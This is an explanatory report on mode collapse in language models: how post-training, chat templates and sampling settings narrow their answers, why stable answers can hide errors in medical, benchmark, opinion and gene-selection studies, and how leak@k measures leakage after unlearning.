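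Knowing a distribution and sampling from it seem to be separate abilities, so someone who wants varied answers may do better to ask the model for the whole list of possible answers and draw from it with an ordinary random number generator. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests whether a model can correct its bias when told about it. One of the prompts states that the model gave the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target distribution.

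It is less clear that the stated probabilities matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many valid answers to compare Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities under the plain request and 77.6% under Zhang and colleagues' original prompt. The probabilities seem to have made little difference, since a matching prompt without them scored 76.3%. Zhang and colleagues did find that Verbalized Sampling had an advantage over list requests in creative writing, so the result may depend on the task. Both studies show that a single request for many answers produces variety that repeated requests for one answer do not.

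### Narrowing without RLHF

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI company Conjecture, described repetitive answers from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. At a temperature of 1, the model almost always answered "are bugs real?" with a statement that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on each token. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the base model's choices were fairly even, with 42 slightly more common. People first blamed RLHF for this behaviour, but text-davinci-002 had not been trained with it.

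The post also tested whether a higher temperature would restore the variety. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text soon degenerated into nonsense. If the training had simply raised every token's probability to some power and rescaled, the right temperature would have reversed it exactly. But the order of the model's favourite numbers also appeared unrelated to the base model's order, which no power above zero could cause. The typicality formula therefore explains only part of what happened to this model. (The power in that formula also applies to whole responses, whereas temperature acts on one token at a time, so the two are equivalent only for one-token answers.)

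The post's original title attributed the collapse to RLHF. Its author later corrected this, both in the post and in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after learning that OpenAI had used a different method on the same human feedback data. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on human-written demonstrations and on samples that raters had given top marks. The observations still stood, but they now showed that supervised fine-tuning could produce a similar collapse.

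A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which had higher entropy than their base models. A commenter disagreed, having found text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, less varied than text-davinci-002. The commenter was relying on an impression from use, and the post described its own experiments as early.

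Keeping only top-rated samples multiplies each response's probability by its chance of a top rating, much as RLHF multiplies it by exp(reward/β). If raters favour familiar text, either method can make the model favour it too.

Supervised fine-tuning can also narrow a model's answers, even without ratings, because it raises the probability of the example answers and doesn't reward alternatives. If the training data held many answers to each prompt, the best-fitting model would reproduce their proportions, but with only one example answer per prompt, it would put all the probability on that answer. A model can't memorise millions of examples completely, but if the example answers resemble one another, it learns their common style and content.

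Training after pretraining doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares the variety of a model's outputs with that of the data it is supposed to imitate. The outputs were less varied than the data in some cases and more varied in others, depending on the model and dataset, and fine-tuning could bring them closer in either case. A fall in diversity after fine-tuning may therefore be a correction if the model's outputs were too varied to begin with.

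### The effect of the chat template

Before a user's message reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a template with special markers that show where the user's turn begins and where the assistant's reply should start. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether this template itself reduces the variety of a model's answers. They gave five instruction-tuned models nine tasks, including story completion, everyday questions and requests for news items, at a temperature of 1. Each model received every task both in its full template and as a bare instruction.

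The bare instruction produced more diverse output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On short-story completion, the average embedding distance for Llama 3 8B doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. Asked for 1,024 random news items inside the template, one model wrote mostly about science, while the bare request also brought out sport, health and politics. The four exceptions were scattered over three models. (Yun and colleagues define topic diversity as entropy scaled to a maximum of 1, yet they report values up to 4.8, so some of those figures must be on a different scale.)

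They then removed the template piece by piece. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones in the same layout raised diversity only modestly. With just the plain words "user" and "assistant", diversity was still well below its level with the bare instruction. When the template was present, entropy was lower in the first steps of a response, so the model settled early on one continuation.

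Some of the additional variety may come from worse answers, because a model without its usual template is more likely to misread the task. When Yun and colleagues trained a model with one format and tested it with another, its scores fell on school mathematics and on following precise instructions, but barely fell on factual knowledge. Still, the weights were the same in both conditions. A tester who measures consistency through a chat interface is measuring the model and its template together, and may be wrong to conclude that the model can no longer produce other answers.

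### Which stage of training does the damage?

Most developers release only a finished model, which makes it hard to tell which training stage narrows the answers. The developers of Olmo 3 also published its intermediate versions and training data. Karouzos and colleagues compared thirteen 7-billion-parameter versions of it, all trained from the same base model.

Three of the versions belong to the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Next came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims at the same optimum as RLHF but trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. The last stage was reinforcement learning, mostly on checkable tasks. The Instruct line also has three versions and went through the same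 stages, but it answers directly. Its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources. Six RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues drew sixteen responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, on fifteen tasks covering summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested opinions. They removed the written reasoning and measured only the final answers. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

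| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, and DPO removed little more. The Instruct line lost far more to DPO than the Think line did and ended with about the same diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since two closely related teachers supply a narrow set of examples. The design only partly supports this explanation, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model. Training on broader data raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level, so some of the Think line's lost diversity was recoverable.

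This may explain why other researchers have traced the collapse to a different stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Liu found supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, produced only one distinct meaning. In the Instruct line, embedding distance on TruthfulQA followed the same pattern, at 0.35 for the base model, 0.33 after fine-tuning and 0.16 after DPO. In the Think line, it had already fallen to 0.12 after fine-tuning.

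The result also depended on the measure. The Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 effective meanings in the base model to 1.8 in the finished models, but the distinct n-gram score often rose. For stories, the Think line's n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A tester who counted only word sequences would have concluded that post-training had made the stories much more varied.

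The RL-Zero versions, which skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO, preserved diversity but gave worse answers. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Think's and Instruct's stories resembled one another more than the base model's did, but a judge model preferred them more than 97% of the time.

Karouzos and colleagues also ran the Think models with reasoning switched off, to test whether writing out the reasoning restricted the answers. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the narrowing is in the weights. Their detailed results for summaries don't fit this claim, though it holds on most other tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it also rose for both sets of news articles. The quality of the summaries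 fell sharply at the same time, so much of the added variety may have been poor work.

They also say that users can't fix the problem at inference time alone. But switching off the reasoning is only one possible intervention, and they did not try asking for several answers at once. The results with Verbalized Sampling and bare instructions suggest that prompts can recover part of the lost diversity.

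### Separating lost errors from lost variety

A model that stops making mistakes will also give less varied answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all sixteen responses and once over only the correct ones. If diversity fell by 0.20 among all responses and by 0.12 among correct ones, 60% of the loss would be genuine narrowing and the rest would come from removing errors.

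By this method, 83% of the loss of diversity on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, was genuine narrowing. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for the simple programming problems in MBPP and under 10% for those in HumanEval. The HumanEval result depends on what counts as a different program, because the Think model's correct programs still had fairly similar structures.

These percentages are approximate. The measure needs at least two correct responses, so it leaves out questions that the base model rarely solved. Four of the six tasks also shared between 7% and 30% of their text with the training data, and a model that has seen a solution may well repeat it. Karouzos and colleagues report similar patterns on the uncontaminated tasks.

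The narrowing had little effect on which GSM8K problems the models could solve. Every version solved 94% to 97% of them at least once in sixteen attempts, including the base model, whose accuracy on a single attempt was only 56%. (A later section examines cases where reinforcement learning reduces the number of solvable problems.) But the narrowing made repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's sixteen answers were nearly always the same.

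On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.2% for Instruct. With sixteen attempts per problem, Instruct solved more, at 98.2% compared with 95.7%. Someone who plans to run each program against tests and retry after failures might therefore prefer Instruct.

On TruthfulQA, majority voting was less accurate than a single greedy answer for every model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to answers converging on the misconception each question was designed to test. This is the unfavourable case in the worked example, where a wrong answer starts out as the most common and further concentration makes it harder to displace.

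### Open-ended questions across many models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of the problem, covering more than 70 models from many developers. Its dataset, INFINITY-CHAT, contains about 26,000 real user requests that have no single right answer. Each model answered 100 of these requests 50 times each at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses to different requests.

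Min-p sampling drops tokens that are improbable relative to the model's top choice, which allows a much higher temperature without producing nonsense. Even with min-p sampling at a temperature of 2, 61% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to "Write a metaphor about time", 25 models produced 1,250 responses that formed two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause, but they suggest that the models may share training data or have been trained on other models' outputs.

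These similarity figures don't show how much of the sameness comes from post-training. Fifty descriptions of the same phone case would have a lot in common whoever wrote them, and Jiang and colleagues say their random pairs only indicate the scale and aren't a matched comparison. To separate the effect of training from that of the question, the study would need answers to the same requests from people or from the corresponding base models. Similarity between models still matters to testers who treat agreement among several models as confirmation. If the models learnt from overlapping data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

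## Studies in which stable answers hid poor performance

Researchers have found real models whose answers barely change even though many of those answers are wrong. The cause is harder to establish, because collapse, a learned error and a tendency to choose the same option can all produce a steady wrong answer. Most of these studies did not try to distinguish between the three.

### Medical questions in five phrasings

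Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, small enough for a rural clinic to run on an ordinary computer. The test used 200 questions each from MedQA (the US medical licensing exam), MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) and PubMedQA (research questions answered yes, no or maybe from an abstract). Hariprasad asked each question in five prompt styles: original, formal, simplified, bare, and a role-play in which the model is a physician taking an exam. In the examples Hariprasad prints, the instructions change but the clinical case does not, so the rewording is fairly mild.

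The models answered at a temperature of 0. Hariprasad measured consistency as the share of the five styles that produced the majority answer, and counted a question as correct if that answer matched the key. Four of the models were instruction-tuned. Of these, Gemma 2 was the smallest, the most consistent and the least accurate on all three sets, while Llama 3.2 was the most accurate.

| Question set | Consistency, Gemma 2 | Consistency, Llama 3.2 | Accuracy, Gemma 2 | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 |
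|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.888 | 0.776 | 40.0% | 49.0% |
| MedMCQA | 0.851 | 0.774 | 43.5% | 55.5% |
| PubMedQA | 0.845 | 0.807 | 33.0% | 65.0% |

MedMCQA was the only dataset on which both gaps were statistically significant. The accuracy gap on MedQA narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and the consistency gap on PubMedQA was not significant (p = 0.11). Hariprasad did not correct the p-values for multiple comparisons.

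Gemma 2 gave the same answer in all five styles on 127 of 200 MedQA questions (63.5%). Of those 127 answers, 77 were wrong and 50 were correct.

| Gemma 2 on MedQA | Questions | Majority answer correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in all five styles | 127 | 50 | 39% |
| Answers varied | 73 | 30 | 41% |
| All questions | 200 | 80 | 40% |

When all five of Gemma 2's answers agreed, they were no more likely to be correct than its majority answers overall. One of the 77 failures involved a woman with recurrent chest pain that woke her at night. The answer key lists isosorbide dinitrate, a nitrate, but Gemma 2 chose propranolol, a beta-blocker, every time.

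The cause of the steady wrong answers is less clear. Hariprasad conjectures that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, passed on the larger model's mistakes. Llama 3.2 is evidence against this, because it was also distilled but was less consistent and more accurate. Gemma 2 could have favored one letter on questions it couldn't otherwise answer, which shuffling the options would have tested. It can't have chosen that letter every time, since its accuracy on MedQA would then have been near 25%. Greedy answers also don't show whether the output distribution was narrow. The study therefore shows consistent errors but doesn't establish that either collapse or a learned misconception caused them.

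Meditron-7B may come closest to always answering "B". Its developers trained it further on medical text but not on following instructions, and it failed to give a valid reply in 22.8% of cases on MedQA and 99.0% on PubMedQA. According to the methods section, the consistency score included invalid replies. If they had counted as matching one another, the PubMedQA score would have been close to 1. Hariprasad reports 0.010, exactly the share of valid replies, so the scoring program apparently treated an invalid reply as matching nothing.

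If the consistency score is the share of replies that match the majority answer, 76.1% of Meditron's MedQA replies did so, and only 77.2% were valid. About 99% of its valid replies therefore matched the majority answer, yet its accuracy was 30%. A model that nearly always chose the same letter would produce figures like these, though only a tally of the letters could confirm that Meditron did. The invalid replies hid this agreement by lowering the consistency score to an unremarkable 0.761.

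The study's small scale limits how far its results generalize. Hariprasad worked alone, sampled 200 questions per set and tested models much smaller than the leading ones. A ten-token limit on replies also cut off some answers before the letter appeared, which lowered the measured consistency of models that start with a preamble.

### Six models with the same scores

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on about 53,000 four-option questions from six benchmarks and counted the different answers each model gave to a question and its five paraphrases. On average, the models gave the same answer to all six versions for 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

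The correlation between consistency and accuracy depended on model size. It was −0.51 among models of up to 15 billion parameters, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, and +0.79 among larger models. According to the study, small models may repeat an answer because they understand little of the question, but this doesn't explain why the most consistent models are also the most often wrong.

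The accuracy figures suggest an explanation that the study does not discuss, which is that some models always chose the same option number. Six models at the bottom of the ranking, from several developers, have almost identical scores: 22% on ARC-Challenge, 25% on HellaSwag, 23% on MMLU, 27% on OpenBookQA, 22% or 23% on RACE and 25% or 26% on SciQ. Random guessing would score near 25% on all of these, and on RACE, which has about 12,000 questions, it would almost never score as low as 22%. If all six models always chose the same option number, each would score exactly the share of questions for which that option is correct. The prompt asked for a number and used "1" as its example, so the option they chose may have been the first.

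If so, these six models would combine perfect consistency with chance accuracy on every benchmark, and they would account for some of the negative correlation among small models. But this behaviour could occur without mode collapse. The study recorded only the most probable token, so a slight preference for "1" would have been enough to make every answer the same. One of the six, Mistral-Nemo-Base, is a base model, so post-training can't explain its behaviour.

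Some of the positive correlation between accuracy and consistency among larger models follows from arithmetic. A model that answers 94% of questions correctly under each of six wordings can get at most 36% of the questions wrong under at least one wording (6% for each), so it must give the same answer to at least 64% of them throughout. High consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can repeat the same wrong answers.

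The study also tested step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote over five attempts. For the models that could handle this, accuracy typically rose by less than 3% while consistency fell by about 7%, so choosing the more consistent method would have slightly reduced accuracy.

### Gene lists that never changed

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, tested larger models on a task with a calculable answer. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each received the same table of statistics about gene activity in lung cancer samples. For each gene, the table gave the size of the difference between two groups of samples (the effect size) and an adjusted p-value, which controls the false discovery rate: the expected share of false alarms among the genes declared significant. The models had to select genes by stated rules, ten times per prompt. Riasat compared their lists with those from DESeq2,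 a standard statistics program, using the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = (number of genes in both lists) / (number of genes in either list)

The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.

| Task | Correct list | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted p-value up to 0.05 | Empty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Adjusted p-value above 0.05, up to 0.10 | 35 genes | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
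| Best 20 of 127 borderline genes | 20 genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Riasat set the temperature to 0, so stable answers were to be expected. On the last task, each model returned exactly the same list in all ten runs, and the other tasks were almost as stable.

The low scores have different explanations. In the first task, no gene met the threshold, so the correct answer was an empty list. Claude's score of 0 means that it listed genes that did not qualify, although Riasat's table describes Claude as failing to recover the significant genes.

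Riasat also reports that in the second task, either Gemini's list or the correct one lay entirely inside the other. Gemini's score is consistent with a list of all 127 borderline genes, whose adjusted p-values run up to 0.15, since 35/127 is 0.28. If Gemini did list all 127, it applied the wrong cut-off every time.

GPT-5.2's score of 0.14 in the third task means that its list shared five of twenty genes with the reference, but this may not be an error. The prompt asked the models to weigh both effect size and adjusted p-value, whereas the reference ranked genes by adjusted p-value alone, so a model that followed the prompt could reasonably disagree with the reference.

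Riasat uses another pair of prompts to measure sensitivity to wording. In one, Riasat tells the models to use both effect size and p-value, and in the other, to rank mainly by effect size and use the p-value only to break ties. Gemini kept three of its twenty genes, GPT-5.2 kept seventeen and Claude kept all twenty. Riasat acknowledges the difference in emphasis but still counts the changes as prompt sensitivity. However, a competent analyst might well produce different lists from these different instructions, so Claude's perfect agreement could be the least reassuring of the three results.

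In another ranking task, Claude returned twenty gene identifiers per run that did not appear in the table, and the invented names recurred from run to run. The model seems not to have used its input. This pattern resembles neither collapse nor a learned error about genes. A fault in how the table was passed to the model would produce the same result, and Riasat reports no check that would rule out such a fault. The whole study also uses a single table.

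### Errors that survive repeated sampling

Greedy decoding makes any answer look stable, so random samples are needed for a stronger demonstration. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took one greedy answer and fifteen samples at a temperature of 0.5 for each question in two sets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). If the greedy answer was wrong and all sixteen answers had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. They compared meanings using a model that checks whether two answers imply each other.

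These errors matter because many error detectors rely on disagreement between samples. Semantic entropy, for example, groups sampled answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, on the theory that a model will give several different answers to a question it can't answer reliably. When every sample repeats the same mistake, there is only one group and the entropy is zero, the value that indicates the lowest risk of error.

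Tan and colleagues measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the range over four models and both question sets.

| Detector | Errors that varied between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
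| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal activity | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy often scored below 0.5 on self-consistent errors because correct answers sometimes vary more than these errors, which by definition hardly vary. In those cases, trusting the steadier answers would have been worse than choosing at random.

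Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed level or rose slightly across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. So as models improve, repeated sampling misses a larger share of their remaining mistakes. Agreement may still be a good sign overall, since larger models also give more correct answers that stay the same across samples.

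The number of self-consistent errors also depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a wrong one-word answer a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2. All fifteen samples would then give the wrong answer less than 4% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all fifteen samples would give it about 40% of the time. Some of these errors might therefore look inconsistent at a higher temperature.

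Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training text or biases from supervised training, but they leave the cause open. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If widespread misconceptions were the main cause, we might expect more overlap, but the Llama model is five times as large and probably learnt more facts, which would also reduce the overlap. The low overlap is why a second model helps detect these errors, and it suggests that many of them are peculiar to one model. It doesn't show whether that model learnt a falsehood or narrowed onto one of several answers it would once have given. Comparing the model with its base model would help to answer this.

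Learned errors are a more convincing explanation for the models' mistakes in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026). Scrum is a method of organising software teams, and its official guide strictly defines each role and rule. Vilar and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on 993 questions, running each of three prompts five times at the models' default settings. All three models scored above the certification's 85% pass mark, and their accuracy barely changed between runs, although individual answers may have changed more.

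Vilar and colleagues examined a selection of the wrong answers and found that models repeatedly overlooked restrictive words, stretched rules too far and followed common workplace usage where it conflicts with the official Scrum guide. We would expect the last pattern if the training text contained more loose descriptions of Scrum than strict ones. This evidence is indirect, because nobody traced the answers back to the training data.

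### Models that approve their own work

Software developers increasingly ask a model to produce something and then check it, so it also matters whether the model is consistent across these two roles. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this in ten models from five developers. In each of twelve tests, a model generates an output with a stated property and later judges whether the output has it. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then tries to solve it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.40 on this test and 0.89 when they judged their own examples of a concept.

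Mancoridis and Hitzig then measured how often each model repeated clinical mistakes from a collection that physicians had confirmed. Models with higher self-agreement repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy on MedQA. They estimated that a 0.2 increase in self-agreement was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

The 440 data points come from only ten models, so they are weaker evidence than 440 independent points would be. The association remained significant after allowing for this (p = 0.036), but it held only between models. Within a single model, agreement on a medical concept did not predict mistakes about that concept. The association also weakened substantially without one of the twelve tests, which checks whether a model endorses a correct answer with incomplete reasoning.

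A tendency to say yes could explain part of the pattern. A model that approves whatever it reads will approve its own output and score well on agreement, much as the model that always answers "B" scores well on rephrased questions. The same model might be poor at noticing when medical advice omits a warning. Mancoridis and Hitzig say more work is needed to separate this bias from consistent use of a concept, so their study doesn't identify collapse or a learned error as the cause.

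### Opinions and simulated people

When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer to a factual question, researchers eventually catch the error by checking an answer key. Opinion questionnaires have no answer key, so researchers can easily mistake consistent answers for a settled view.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested four families of models on three sets of objective questions and three sets of opinion questions, including the Political Compass Test and items from the World Values Survey. They altered each question in seven ways that should not affect the answer, and ran the models at a temperature of 0. The average majority share was 0.849 for objective questions and 0.787 for opinion questions, but it differed greatly between the kinds of alteration.

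| Change to the prompt | Objective questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Different layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |

When words were replaced with synonyms, the models' opinions appeared as stable as their answers to exam questions, but they were much less stable when the options were reordered. A model that favors a certain position in the list will give the same answer under any rewording that leaves the list alone, so its apparent opinion may be little more than a preference for the first or last option.

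The figures for option order need some caution. When a question had a correct answer, Kamal and colleagues tracked it through the shuffling, but they are less explicit about how they matched shuffled opinion answers. If the program compared letters instead of the options behind them, a model with a steady opinion would look unsteady. The other rows don't have this problem, and they show that changing the layout or labels disturbs opinions more than substituting synonyms does. The most likely source of false stability in this study is a habit tied to the answer format. The study provides no evidence of collapse or of a learned error, though a learned error would be hard to define for an opinion.

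Uniform answers cause another problem when researchers use a model to simulate a group of people. Suppose 60% of a population agrees with a statement, and a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.6. With greedy decoding, all of a thousand simulated respondents agree. With sampling at a temperature of 1, about 600 agree, which matches the population. If training has sharpened the distribution by the power of 3 used in the earlier example, the same sampling gives about 770, and the minority shrinks from 40% to about 23%.

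A model whose answers vary too little can still match the average human answer. If half of the people surveyed choose 2 on a seven-point scale and the other half choose 6, the average is 4. A model that answers 4 for everyone matches this average but gets every individual answer wrong. Its answers also can't show how opinions vary with age or income, because they are the same for everyone. To detect this, researchers need to compare the spread of simulated and real answers, both overall and within groups.

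The cause of the stable answers matters here too. One possible cause is greedy decoding, which is easy to rule out by sampling. Another is that post-training narrowed the answers, which a comparison with the base model can show. A third is that the model ignores the description of the person it is supposed to simulate. In that case it fails the second half of genuine robustness, because the person's circumstances should sometimes change the answer.

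Collapse might also be mistaken for a stable personality. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) compares older chat models with recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The newer assistants are more capable but seem to nostalgebraist less coherent as characters. The older ones seem strikingly "mode-collapsed", with more formulaic replies, less variation in sentence length and fewer sudden changes of direction.

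If this impression is right, some of the older assistants' coherence came from a narrow range of outputs. But nostalgebraist presents it as a subjective observation, and a model can vary its prose while expressing very uniform opinions. A proper test would involve asking old and new models the same personal questions many times, and measuring variety in style separately from variety in stated beliefs.

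## Suppressed knowledge and blanket refusal

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget chosen information, such as a person's private details or the text of a copyrighted book. Testers usually check it by asking about the information and seeing whether the model still answers correctly. A model can pass by giving the same harmless reply every time, but that reply doesn't show whether the model has lost the information or has only become unlikely to output it.

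### Removing information and suppressing it

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish two goals that are often both called "unlearning": removal, which eliminates the effect of particular training data on a model's parameters, and suppression, which keeps particular content out of the model's outputs. A developer can't simply delete a document from a trained model, because nobody can find the document's effect among the parameters. The usual standard for removal is to train a new model without the document, which is often too expensive.

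Achieving one goal does not guarantee the other. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him, because models generalise from other material. Conversely, a filter can block every mention of a fact without changing the model's parameters.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removal. If D is the training data and F is the part to be forgotten (the forget set), unlearning succeeds when

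distance(unlearned model, model retrained on D without F) ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance and the distance can compare either the models' parameters or their behaviour. Under this definition, a lower score on questions about F is not always better. A retrained model may still get some answers partly right from general knowledge, and a model that refuses them all has moved away from the target. The definition also covers skills. Suppose a developer must unlearn a set of worked mathematics solutions. A model that declines those particular problems, but still solves others with reasoning it learnt from the solutions, has not unlearned them.

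Many unlearning methods are based on gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the forget set's answers. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, classifies these methods as intended to remove knowledge but concludes that they often only suppress it. No theory guarantees that reversing the training signal undoes its effects, and supposedly forgotten answers have reappeared under different prompts and after further training on other material.

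### What a single greedy answer misses

Most unlearning benchmarks record one greedy answer per question. Suppose that after unlearning, the forgotten answer still has a probability of 2% and a harmless reply has most of the rest. Greedy decoding never produces the forgotten answer, but 64 samples at a temperature of 1 have a 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%, chance of including it at least once.

The first few tokens may be the main obstacle to producing a longer answer. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 replies from an unlearned model to a question about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After the pound sign, the correct first digit had an average probability of only 0.18, but the average rose to 0.86 by the last digits. These averages come from just two samples that leaked the answer, but they fit the pattern we would expect if unlearning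 had made the model less likely to start the answer and left the rest of it intact.

A run of clean samples is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, use a standard confidence limit from statistics to bound the probability that the next sample leaks. If none of n samples leaked, the upper limit at confidence 1 − α is

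limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, one clean sample only shows that the probability is below 95%. Sixty-four clean samples lower the limit to 4.6%, which is still too high to rule out the 2% in the example, and a thousand lower it to 0.3%.

### Measuring the most revealing answer

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled responses. If S is a response's score, from 0 for revealing nothing to 1 for giving the full answer, then

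leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k)]

When every score is 0 or 1, this is the probability that at least one of the k samples leaks, so it is pass@k with leaks counted instead of correct answers.

A tester could draw exactly k samples and record the highest score. That estimate is unbiased but noisy. A steadier one comes from drawing n samples, with n larger than k, and averaging the highest score over every possible group of k. With the scores sorted from s₁ (the lowest) to s_n, and s₀ set to 0, the average is

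estimate = Σ (s_j − s_{j−1}) × (1 − C(j−1, k) / C(n, k)), summed over j = 1 to n

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The second bracket is the share of groups that contain at least one sample ranked j or higher. The estimate is unbiased because any group of k independent samples has the same distribution as k fresh ones.

If c of the n samples leak and the rest reveal nothing, the sum reduces to 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k). For example, four leaks in 200 samples give an estimate of 79% for k = 64. A model with a true leak probability of 2% would sometimes leak three times in 200 samples and sometimes five or six, and the estimates average 73% over many such experiments.

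### How leakage grows with more samples

Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 samples per question on three benchmarks. TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and the model must forget 20 of those authors. MUSE-News tests whether the model has forgotten BBC news articles, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, here in biology. The models were small, with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

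The table shows leak@k for TOFU at a temperature of 1. A response scored 1 if a separate model judged that it implied the right answer, and 0 otherwise. The last column gives the average score on authors that the model was supposed to remember.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 | Authors to remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
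| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the material the model should keep. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a gentler form of gradient ascent, and BLUR-NPO changes how training balances forgetting against keeping. LoUK is another published variant. NPO+ENT and PMC are both designed to narrow the model's answers.

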